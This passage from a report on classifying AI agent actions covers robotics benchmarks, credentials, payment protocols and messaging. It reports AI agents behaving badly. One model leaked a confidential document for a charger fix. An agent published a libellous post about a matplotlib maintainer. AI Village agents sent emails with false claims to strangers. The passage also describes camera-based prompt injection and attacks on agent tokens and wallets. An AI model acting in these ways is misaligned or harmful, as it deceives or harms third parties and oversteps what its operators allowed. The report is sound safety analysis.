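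Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score an agent lower if people have to interpret and act on its output. This is reasonable when those people understand the task and can refuse, as the open-source maintainer did in the AISI incident. But a courier carrying a sealed box lacks that understanding. If an agent divides a harmful job among several workers, each may see only a harmless errand and have no reason to refuse.

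### Language models controlling robots

In robots that use language models, the language model usually plans and writes high-level instructions, and a separate controller turns these into motor movements. The controller is often a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a neural network trained to convert camera images and an instruction into movement.

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested only the planning part, using a wheeled robot with a camera and no arms. The model could drive, turn, go to a point on a map, take photos and send messages. The main task was to go to the kitchen, wait for someone to load the butter, deliver it and return to the charging dock. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of six models, succeeded 40% of the time on average across this task and five component tasks. Three people who controlled the robot with the same tools averaged 95%. In one task,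 the recipient had moved away from the place marked on the map, and the robot had to notice and ask where they were. People succeeded at this task every time, but none of the models ever did.

The robot also had accidents, such as driving off the edge of some stairs while approaching them to take a photograph and warn people. In another test, the researchers led the models to believe that the battery was low and the charger broken, and offered to fix the charger in exchange for a picture of a confidential document on an unattended laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture, though Sharrock and colleagues suspect that it did not recognise the document as confidential. The harm in this case was digital. A robot with a camera can record what is visible in any room it can enter and send it to others.

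Language models have been much more successful at programming robots. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) asked two teams of employees, none of them robotics experts, to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 attempt the work without a human team. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, it took an average of under 10 minutes, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without.

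These tasks mostly involved software, such as connecting to the robot dog's sensors and writing a program to control it. Opus 4.7 failed at the physical part because, although it could position the dog behind the ball, it could not nudge the ball back gently enough. People managed this by hand with some practice. A researcher also plugged in the laptop and approved the model's commands.

Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes Drone-Bench, a test by Andon Labs that divides finding and following a person in an office into five sub-tasks. Andon Labs' staff wrote a baseline program for each sub-task with the help of coding agents. The best of 15 models, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the baseline on average in three sub-tasks. On the real drone, it followed a person more closely than the baseline program. But it could not fly from room to room because it had built an inaccurate map of the office,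 and it flew into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

### The control interface matters as much as the model

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested the same models with several kinds of access to a robot. When the models had to choose every gripper movement for a simulated arm in a kitchen, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of tasks. Every model did much better when a vision-language-action model (VLA) proposed the movements and the language model could accept, change or replace them.

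Most models would have done even better if they had let the VLA act without intervening, because they often overrode its good proposals. But the strongest models helped on three unfamiliar tasks that the VLA could not do by itself. Without the VLA, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on a subset of ten tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it could place a cursor on the gripper's camera image to identify an object and its distance.

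Berman and colleagues conclude that evaluations must treat access level as a core part of the system. A model that scores 5.5% with one interface may look harmless, but a company that deploys it would probably add a trained controller. Upgrading the controller can therefore increase physical risk even if the language model and robot stay the same.

Most of these figures will probably soon be out of date. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that a robotics company completed 11 of 15 household challenges within months, although the designer of the challenges had expected them to take years.

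### Recognising danger and avoiding it

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASIMOV-2.0, a safety benchmark built at Google. In one part, models read about situations based on hospital injury reports, such as a small child with a pill in its mouth, and say which injury is most likely. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3%. In another part, models are told a robot's limits, for example that it cannot lift more than 20 kg, and must point to objects in a picture that the robot can safely handle. Models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The benchmark has no human score for comparison because human raters supplied the correct answers.

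The models could therefore name a danger in words much more reliably than they could apply a limit to what they saw. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a similar gap between knowledge and action in an agent that reasoned explicitly about obstacles and then made plans that ignored them. In another evaluation it covers, researchers stopped testing a frontier model on a real robot after the model's unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

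Robots are also open to prompt injection through their cameras. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes an attack called CHAI, which places deceptive text in a room where the robot will see it. An attacker could write to configuration A's mailbox from anywhere, but to use CHAI would have to get a sign in front of the robot.

### Reversibility, speed and scale

Whether an effect is physical is a poor guide to whether anyone can reverse it. A robot that puts a box on the wrong shelf can usually move it back, but a serious injury cannot be undone. If configuration C sends a scan of the owner's passport to a stranger, nobody can take the information back. Stein mentions agents in commercial use that exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records by mistake. A lost payment can also be permanent, especially in cryptocurrency.

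Robots are also slow compared with software. A warehouse robot that moves one box every two minutes could misplace at most 720 boxes in a day, all in one building. The payroll assistant in the earlier example could change the bank details of all 400 employees in one call.

Software agents can be scaled up faster than robots, because an operator can start a thousand more in minutes, while a thousand more robots have to be bought, delivered and maintained. Cost still limits the number of robots. An index of US job tasks, summarised by Anthropic, found that robots could do three-quarters of physical tasks, mostly in limited settings, but were cost-competitive for only 0.3% of them. Stein points out that software copies also tend to fail together, because a flaw in one model affects every agent built on it.

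Software can have physical effects on a large scale through connected devices because the machines are already in people's homes. One boiler that comes on by mistake wastes some fuel, but 100,000 electric heaters of 3 kW each coming on at once would draw 300 megawatts, about the output of a small power station. Nassi and colleagues note that sending their invitation to more people takes almost no extra effort. An assistant with access to thousands of heating systems should therefore rank above a clumsy household robot.

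### Where the physical axis helps

The distinction is most useful where a machine could injure someone nearby. A robot can hit a person who never agreed to interact with it and who cannot ignore it as they could a message. Language models are too slow to prevent this by themselves. According to Berman and colleagues, a legged robot needs about 83 corrections a second to stay balanced, while models that do not reason first can produce only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The researchers had to pause the simulator while the models chose their next movement. Even if a model detects a child in the robot's path, it may respond several seconds too late to prevent a collision.

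Safety engineers therefore use limits that apply regardless of the model's output, such as caps on force and speed and an emergency stop. Jindal and colleagues drew on two such standards, one for industrial robots and one on limiting the power and force of robots that work beside people. Google also trains its robotics models to call for a stop when someone comes too close, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so an operator still needs a separate stop mechanism.

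Google's newer benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, is closer to the question of access. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) says it tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe commands proposed by the VLA and asks for human help when it is uncertain. But *ARC* (2026) argues that such tests cannot certify a complete robot or determine what it may do at a particular site. A robot that is safe in an empty warehouse at night may be unsafe there during a school visit.

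The law also treats machines differently from most software. In the European Union, for example, a manufacturer has to show that a machine meets safety requirements before selling it. An agent that controls such a machine is subject to rules that don't apply to a mail assistant.

The harm an agent could cause is often a better test of whether its actions have physical effects than the type of equipment it controls. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. This restriction would also exclude an agent that only edits drug doses in a hospital's records, although it moves nothing and most schemes would call it digital.

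For an agent without a robot, the operator has to find out who or what acts on its output, and whether anyone checks that output first. Configuration C, which its owner would reasonably describe as a digital agent, could get the heating turned off in a whole block of flats if its address book includes a building manager who follows emailed instructions without phoning to confirm them.

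## What authority do accounts, credentials and money give an agent?

The building manager would act on configuration C's email because it comes from the owner's address. C can use that address because it holds a *credential*, data that a program presents to show that it is allowed to act. Agents mostly use four kinds of credentials.

| Credential | How it works | Usual limits | How the owner withdraws it |
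|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Whoever enters it logs in as the owner | Those of the account itself, unless the site asks for a second check | Change it, which also locks out every other program that uses it |
| API key | A program attaches a long string of characters to each request | Depends on the service, and some keys carry full rights and never expire | Delete the key |
| Session cookie | A site gives it to the browser after login, and the browser returns it with each request | Anything the logged-in person can do, until the session ends | End the session |
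| OAuth token | A service issues it to a particular program after the owner approves a list of uses | The approved uses, called *scopes*, and an expiry date | Cancel that program's access |

OAuth 2.0 is the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may see someone's calendar. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, illustrate it with a calendar service that wants to read a user's itinerary from an airline. The exchange goes roughly as follows:

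1. The calendar service sends the user to the airline's own login page, along with a list of what it wants to read.
2. The user logs in and approves the list. The calendar service never sees the password.
3. The airline issues an access token to the calendar service.
4. The calendar service attaches the token to each request, and the airline refuses any request that is out of scope or arrives after the token expires.

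OAuth also lets access continue while the user is away. The airline can issue a longer-lasting *refresh token*, which the calendar service exchanges for new access tokens. An agent whose access tokens expire after an hour may therefore keep its access for months.

### Credentials add actions without adding tools

Suppose the owner of the laptop saves a file containing an API key for a hotel-booking service. Configuration D could already send requests to the service from its shell, but the service rejected them. With the key, D can make and cancel reservations. Its tools are the same as before, so a classification based on its list of tools would miss the change.

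An inbox can also work as a credential, because many sites reset a forgotten password by emailing a link. Configuration A could only show the owner such a link. D could request the reset, read the email and open the link, which would give it access to every account that uses that address for resets and requires no second check.

In August 2025, attackers used stolen credentials of this kind to take data from companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and support records. The credentials were OAuth tokens held by Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites. Google's threat intelligence team reported that the attackers exported data from many of these accounts between 8 and 18 August and searched it for passwords and cloud keys. Google counted more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. The attackers didn't need anyone's password, and a second login check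 would not have stopped them, because the customers had already logged in when they approved Drift. Salesforce and Drift's owner, Salesloft, cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

The chat agent did not misbehave, but its tokens let anyone who held them export records in bulk. A chat agent only needs to look up or record one visitor at a time.

### The dimensions of authority

Two agents with the same booking tool can have very different authority, depending on the credential behind it.

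| Dimension | Wide authority | Narrow authority |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent logs in as the owner | The agent has its own identity, linked to the owner |
| Scope | Anything the account allows | Booking rooms, but not changing the owner's details |
| Duration | Until the owner remembers to cancel it | One hour |
| Revocation | The owner has to change a password that other programs use | The owner can cancel this agent's access alone |
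| Passing on | Anyone who copies the credential can use it | The credential works only with a secret key that the agent's software holds |
| Spending limit | Whatever the card allows | $200, at one hotel |

These dimensions vary independently. An agent with a token that expires in an hour can still empty an account before then, while a permanent key that only allows flight price lookups does little harm if stolen. Product descriptions often call a credential "scoped" or "short-lived", but each term describes only one dimension in the table.

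An agent's ability to pass on its credentials matters most when it starts other agents. If it gives each one a copy of its own credential, they all have its full authority, and the owner can't cancel one agent's access without cancelling the rest.

### Giving the agent its own identity

An agent that logs in with its owner's credentials gets the owner's authority on the site, which can't distinguish between the two. South and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a text-only agent for diagnosis and lets it log in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as a doctor and grants it access to every record, including a specialist's video assessment that it can't process. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the portal had identified the login as an agent's, it could have prompted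 a person to review the video.

Their alternative is *authenticated delegation*, in which a service can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for and what that person has allowed. It extends OpenID Connect, the part of the OAuth family that handles login, and uses three tokens:

- The **user's ID token** identifies the person, as in an ordinary login.
- The **agent-ID token** identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
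- The **delegation token** authorises this agent to act for this person. The person signs it, and it contains references to the other two tokens, any limits on scope, and conditions such as an expiry time or an address for checking whether the person has revoked it.

The person first logs in to an identity provider and registers the agent there, or the agent's vendor registers it automatically. A hotel that receives the delegation token can then check all three tokens with the provider before accepting a booking. The hotel's log would show that the agent made the booking, and the owner could cancel the agent's authority without changing a password.

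An agent with its own identity can still be hijacked, and it can then do anything its valid delegation token permits, so the token's scope matters more than the agent's identity. South and colleagues distinguish *task scoping*, which limits what the agent may do, from *resource scoping*, which limits the files, services and tools it may use. They recommend building on resource scoping, because ordinary software can enforce a list of resources even if someone tricks the model. Plain-language instructions are easier to write but too ambiguous to rely on alone.

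One proposal combines plain-language rules with formal access lists. A person writes a rule such as "read and write the folders about projectAlpha, but not the financial ones". A model turns it into a list that blocks a folder called "financials2023", and the person checks the list before it takes effect. The check is essential because the model could easily overlook a folder of salary data called "team".

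Existing login systems were not designed for AI agents. OAuth and similar standards were designed for software that behaves predictably and for requests that each have a single identity behind them, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers. The FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, now has a working group on agent authentication, chaired by people from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI.

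### Paying under a signed mandate

To let an agent buy a flight, South and colleagues prefer having it log in to a booking service that stores the card securely and enforces a spending limit. The simplest method is to put the card number and budget in the agent's prompt, but they advise against it because only the model's reliability would then protect the card.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does something similar for any shop that adopts it. Suppose the owner wants an agent to book a room in Lisbon overnight for at most $200. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go as follows:

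1. The agent drafts two *open mandates*, one setting out what it may buy and the other how it may pay. Both contain a public key that identifies the agent.
2. A *trusted surface*, such as a confirmation screen in a payment app, shows the mandates to the owner, who signs them. This screen must not use a language model.
3. The agent chooses a room, and the hotel sends it a signed checkout with the details and price.
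4. The agent fills in two *closed mandates* for this checkout and signs them with its private key. The payment mandate contains a digital fingerprint of the checkout, so nobody can use it to pay for a different one.
5. The agent sends the payment mandate to a *credential provider*, the company that holds the owner's payment details. The provider compares it with the owner's limits and releases a payment credential. The card network may also check the mandate.
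6. The hotel compares the checkout mandate with its own offer and the owner's limits, then asks its payment processor to take the money.
7. The processor checks that the credential belongs to this checkout. The agent then receives signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

If the owner is awake, they can sign the final checkout directly, which is close to ordinary online shopping.

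AP2's *Payment Mandate* can set limits such as a maximum amount, a list of approved payees, a range of dates, a number of repeat payments and a total budget. In the sample mandate, the agent has an hour to pay one shop up to $200, and it spends $199.

Ordinary code outside the agent checks these limits, so a prompt injection cannot raise them. An injection can still make the agent book a bad room for $199. The agent also drafts the mandates, so after reading hostile text it could propose loose limits, which the owner might sign without reading.

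Some protections also depend on companies implementing the rules carefully. An agent must not present an open mandate again unless the earlier attempt was rejected, but a hijacked agent could ignore this, so the companies checking mandates have to refuse a second use. A budget works only if someone adds up past payments. The maximum amount should be a whole number of cents, but one published example is 100.50, and a program that confused cents with dollars would set a limit 100 times too high or too low.

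BIAN, which proposes a rival design called the *Agent Governance Protocol*, objects that AP2 cannot revoke an agent's authority while it runs, so a compromised agent continues until someone notices and every payment processor updates its list. BIAN's comparison uses the names of AP2's earlier mandates, which PayPal described as covering the user's intent, the shopping cart and the payment. Version 0.2 of AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish, which limits the damage but doesn't provide a way to stop the agent immediately. BIAN also objects that disputes would have no evidence, but AP2's signed receipts now at least partly address this.

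### Single-use tokens and automatic payments

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025 for purchases inside chat assistants. The assistant asks the shop's server to open a checkout and shows the user the price. When the user confirms, the assistant's operator sends the payment details to the shop's payment processor, which returns a token limited to that checkout, a maximum amount and an expiry time. The shop then charges the token. This limits spending as tightly as AP2 does, but the shop has to trust that the assistant's operator got the user's approval, while a shop using AP2 can check a signed mandate.

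A third protocol, x402, needs no approval for individual purchases. It takes its name from a web status code, "402 Payment Required", that went almost unused after its definition in 1997. According to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), the steps are:

1. The agent requests something from a server, such as a piece of data.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price, an address for payment and the digital currencies it accepts.
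3. The agent's wallet signs a payment, which settles on a blockchain, a shared public ledger.
4. The server sends the data.

An agent that pays from a blockchain wallet needs no account or API key, and nobody has to confirm the purchase. The wallet can have its own spending rules, but without them the agent can spend the whole balance. Blockchain payments are also hard to reverse, because only the recipient can send the money back.

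AP2, the Agentic Commerce Protocol and x402 differ in who sets or enforces the spending limit. Under AP2, the credential provider and the shop enforce limits the user signed. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the payment processor enforces a limit on a single purchase. With x402, the user has to set the limit on the wallet before the agent starts.

### How much agents pay

No standard has won. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) describes the standards as layers of a protocol stack more than as rivals. Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*, and Mastercard contributed a related system for recording what a user authorised. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company that created x402, handed it to a foundation that the Linux Foundation (2026) opened in July.

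EMVCo, which maintains the standards for chip cards, is working on a way for the companies involved in a card payment to see what a consumer authorised an agent to do (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026). In November, Visa released a new version of its wallet for agents (PYMNTS, *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents*, 2026).

The figures on use mostly cover x402, because its payments are public, and they depend heavily on what one counts. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, found more than 138 million agent payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain. FintecDaily counts over 165 million payments across all blockchains, worth more than $50 million, or an average of about 30 cents. On Base, 87% of payments were for 10 cents or less, and the largest category was payment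 for using AI models.

Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives a much lower adjusted total of about $15.0 million across 109.6 million payments. Forkast, citing Artemis Analytics, reports that over 95% of x402 activity was machines testing the system. It also reports that some wallets were paying themselves. CoinDesk estimated real commerce in March 2026 at about $28,000 a day, which would come to roughly $10 million a year. The Machine Payments Protocol, which Stripe built with Tempo, handled about $25,000 in its first few weeks. Agents can clearly pay without a person, but these sums are still tiny beside ordinary online shopping.

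### Tracking payment tools

Financial regulators want to know about agent payments before they become large. In a trial with the UK's financial authorities, Stein tested counting the public MCP servers that include a payment tool as one way to do this. The count rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, and many of the new tools paid in cryptocurrency. The authorities worry that such payments have less oversight, are harder to reverse and could happen on a much larger scale.

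The number of payment servers grew about 34-fold, while Stein's count of all public agent tools grew 36-fold over roughly the same period. Payment servers may therefore have grown no faster than agent tools in general, although one figure counts servers and the other counts tools. However, Stein finds that high-stakes financial occupations have more action tools than the overall pattern would predict. The classification of payment servers is also uncertain, as human reviewers agreed with it 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42.

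A register of published payment tools does not measure how many payments agents make, and it misses payments made without those tools. Configuration D, for example, could buy a ticket through a browser logged in to the owner's airline account. Stein sees monitoring published tools as most useful early on, to decide which companies regulators should interview. Later, regulators could measure agents' share of all transactions and whether many agents tend to pay at the same time. If many agents withdrew money at once, they could cause what Stein calls an "agent bank run", a risk that so far remains theoretical.

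### A worked example of maximum loss

Suppose an agent can spend up to $50 per payment and make 20 payments an hour. It goes wrong at 10 p.m., and its owner stops it at 10 a.m. If nothing else limits it, then:

maximum loss = number of agents × cap per payment × payments per hour × hours until someone stops them

With these invented figures, the total is 1 × $50 × 20 × 12 = $12,000, or 240 times the cap meant to protect the owner. Adding other limits changes which one restricts the total.

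| Arrangement | Maximum loss | What stops the spending |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no other limit | $12,000 | The owner notices |
| One agent whose authority expires after an hour | $1,000 | Expiry |
| One agent with a $300 total budget | $300 | The budget |
| Ten agents, no other limit | $120,000 | The owner notices |
| Ten agents with a $300 budget each | $3,000 | The budgets |
| Ten agents with $300 each, sharing an account that holds $2,000 | $2,000 | The account balance |

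Tightening one limit achieves very little when another limit determines the loss. With a $300 budget, the agent can spend everything in six payments over about 18 minutes. Halving the cap on each payment to $25 would mean twelve payments over about 36 minutes, but the loss would still be $300. Without a budget, the same change would cut the loss from $12,000 to $6,000.

If a $300 budget applies to each payee separately, an agent with 15 approved payees can spend $4,500. The payments company Dakota therefore lets a customer add a payee to an agent's rule only if the rule also caps the total amount or number of payments. Dakota also counts scheduled payments against the budget before they go out, which matters because a payment scheduled at midnight might still go out after the owner stops the agent at 10 a.m.

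An x402 wallet capped at 10 cents per payment could still lose $360 an hour if the agent paid once a second.

Aixbt, an AI agent that posted about cryptocurrency, lost 55.5 ether, worth about $106,000, in March 2025. Its maintainer said that an attacker got into the agent's control dashboard and queued two fraudulent replies, which led the agent to send the money. With a cap of $100 per payment, the attacker would have needed more than a thousand transfers to take the same amount, and someone might have noticed. Stein also mentions criminals who manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. In cases like these, the size of the loss depends as much on the wallet's spending limits as on how the attacker got in.

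### What narrow credentials cost

The Frontier Model Forum describes an ideal in which an agent receives each permission only when a task needs it and loses it immediately afterwards. Some products already offer one-time access to sensitive information, or a logged-out mode in which the agent browses without the user's credentials. But as the Forum points out, much of an agent's value lies in recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar every day from new email. If configuration A needed approval each morning, its owner would get no summary on any day they forgot to give it.

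Frequent requests for approval also make people more likely to approve without checking, a problem South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue". They suggest letting fixed rules handle routine actions and asking the user only about rare or sensitive ones. Deciding which actions are sensitive is difficult, and a system that misjudges this either interrupts the user constantly or lets a serious mistake through.

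Limits also differ in how often they interrupt the owner. In the worked example, an agent whose authority expires every hour would need eleven renewals to work through the night, and it would stop at 11 p.m. if the owner was asleep. The $300 budget requires no renewals and allows a smaller loss, but it can delay a task that turns out to be more expensive than expected. If the only room left near the conference costs $320, the agent has to wait for its owner to wake up, and by then someone else may have booked it.

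## Are messages, posts and phone calls a separate class of action?

When configuration C of the mailbox agent accepts the invitation to Lisbon, little changes on any computer beyond some text in the owner's sent folder and the organisers' inbox. But the owner can't take the message back, and the organisers may now reserve a place, print a badge and expect a payment. A message takes effect through what its recipient decides to do, so an agent can use the same mail tool to wish a colleague happy birthday or to hire a stranger for an errand.

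### Where existing schemes put a message

NIST's list of tools by purpose puts social media posting tools under software extensions, along with calendars, and phone calls under human interaction. Email isn't on the list. This division is based more on the technology than on the effect, since a post that a thousand people read involves more human interaction than one call.

The other schemes mostly cover the risks that messages pose to the sender. Meta's Rule of Two, for example, treats external communication mainly as a way for an attacker to steal data or misuse the agent, and omits spam, which harms the recipient.

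Another approach from NIST's workshop fits better. It sorts tools by risk, including whether an action has lingering effects and whether anyone can reverse it. By that test, emails, public posts and phone calls belong in a class of their own, separate from private calendar entries. That class is very broad, and an operator needs to know four more things about any message.

Messages differ in who receives them. Configuration A writes only to its owner, who can check the answer against the mailbox. A colleague who receives an odd message can phone the owner, but a stranger has little to compare it with. A public post can reach people neither the agent nor its operator intended, and they can copy it. Recipients may also be other agents. In *Agents of Chaos*, a set of eleven case studies, some agents passed libellous claims to one another.

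C writes from its owner's address, so the organisers will treat its reply as the owner's word, and C can commit the owner to a conference without any persuasive skill. An agent with its own account is less likely to commit anyone to anything, but a recipient who wants to complain may not be able to find the person responsible.

Ordinary code in the mail tool can add a notice to every message telling the recipient that an AI wrote it. This is more reliable than instructing the model to mention it.

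The number of people an agent can message depends on its tool. Writing 20 careful emails takes a person a morning, but an agent whose tool accepts a list of addresses can reach thousands of people in one call.

### How persuasive AI is in conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of AI against skilled persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The table shows how much their agreement changed compared with a neutral chat about something else.

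| Human persuaders | Change they caused (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for bonuses. Eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

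In a separate experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers with professional fundraising experience increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive. A cap on the length and speed of an agent's replies may therefore make each conversation less persuasive as well as reduce the number of conversations.

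Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the people's effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

The participants were paid, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use. It assigned 3,160 people to a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

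Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that AI persuasion has such large effects outside studies.

An agent with a mail tool falls between these two experiments. It can start a conversation with someone who never opened a chatbot, but it can't make that person keep reading for 14 minutes. Neither experiment measured how people respond to unsolicited messages from agents, so the figures are a poor guide to what C could achieve by writing to strangers. They are more relevant to an agent that answers a company's customers, who have a reason to stay in the conversation.

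### Does it help to know that an AI is writing?

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in disputing it.

Labelling one-way messages as AI-generated does not seem to make them less persuasive. In a survey experiment with over 1,500 Americans, policy messages labelled as AI-generated were as persuasive as those labelled as written by an expert, even though most participants believed the labels (Hedrih, 2026, *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*).

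In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on all 60 policy issues tested, by an estimated 2 points or more on each, while a plain AI label had only a small effect. The issues were chosen because AI had already proved persuasive on them, so the reductions may be smaller elsewhere.

A label can still be useful for other reasons, as a case from February 2026 illustrates.

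### The matplotlib post

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. An agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh rejected it. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. According to heise's *WTF*, the agent complained in the post that its 36% improvement was unwelcome while Shambaugh's own 25% was fine. A day later the agent published an apology, but the original post stayed online.

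Shambaugh already suspected that the account belonged to an AI. He writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – Forensics and More Fallout* that he therefore knew the 1,100-word post did not come from an obsessive person who might hurt him.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. They said they had told the agent to blog often and handle its own replies. When the agent reported comments from other developers, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they did not order the post or read it before publication. The agent also had a personality file with instructions to have strong opinions and not back down.

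Nobody can check this account. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward*, Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. The activity record supports the first explanation, because the post appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch in which the agent worked at regular intervals day and night. Even if that explanation is right, the operator had told the agent to set up a public website and let it post there without review. The combative lines in the agent's personality file may have come from the operator or from the agent, which could edit the file.

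The agent ran on an isolated machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's private data but not Shambaugh, who had no way to find out who was responsible. The delegation tokens that South and colleagues propose would have let a website trace the agent to a person.

### The AI Village emails

AI Village is a long-running project in which agents from several developers pursue open-ended goals, each with its own computer, internet access and Google account. In late 2025, its Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and journalists, first to reduce poverty and then to promote a puzzle game. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that most of the emails contained false claims. One charity, Heifer International, had declined to use the agents' benefits-screening tool. The agents first called this reply "social proof", then claimed in later emails that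 the charity had validated the tool and was using it worldwide. Most of the addresses were also invented, so only a few dozen messages reached anyone.

That December, the organisers asked the agents to do "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness" as they could in a week, and to get confirmation that each was appreciated. The agents mostly sent thank-you emails to well-known programmers and teachers, including Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, who answered "Stop." AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), an AI-written summary, counts 157 acts by Christmas Day and one confirmed warm reply, from a chair-caning business.

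Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, used the project's logs to reconstruct how an agent sent one of these emails. The agent found the address of Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, in the public record of a code change. It typed and sent the message through the ordinary Gmail page about six minutes after logging that it had the address. Pike was furious, even though the email named the model that wrote it and included a notice that the sender was an AI.

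The organisers set a goal that rewarded quantity, though they did not tell the agents to email anyone. According to AI Village's blog, they strongly avoid intervening so that they can observe what agents do. After the complaints, they banned unsolicited emails, and later proposals and comments on GitHub, and the agents complied. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, conceded that the ban should probably have come sooner.

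Willison first thought the organisers should have disabled the email accounts, but then realised that an agent with a browser could open a free account elsewhere. Removing an agent's mail tool therefore rules out communication actions only if its other tools can't reach a site that sends messages.

Agents now also write to people on their own initiative while pursuing a task. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces an email whose sender introduces itself as an autonomous Claude instance with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. The rules it listed barred it from posing as its operator or a human, but apparently not from writing to strangers.

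### Rules on calls and disclosure

In February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that existing limits on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI-generated voices. JD Supra, a legal publisher, points out that the ruling does not ban these voices outright, despite the FCC's press release headline, "FCC makes AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal". *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (Inside Global Tech, 2024) explains that a telemarketer needs the called person's prior written consent unless an exemption applies. The limits apply even if a live person controls the voice during the call, so they depend on how the call sounds and not on how autonomous the caller is. Since the Supreme Court decided *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* in June 2025, trial judges can interpret the underlying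 law themselves instead of following the FCC.

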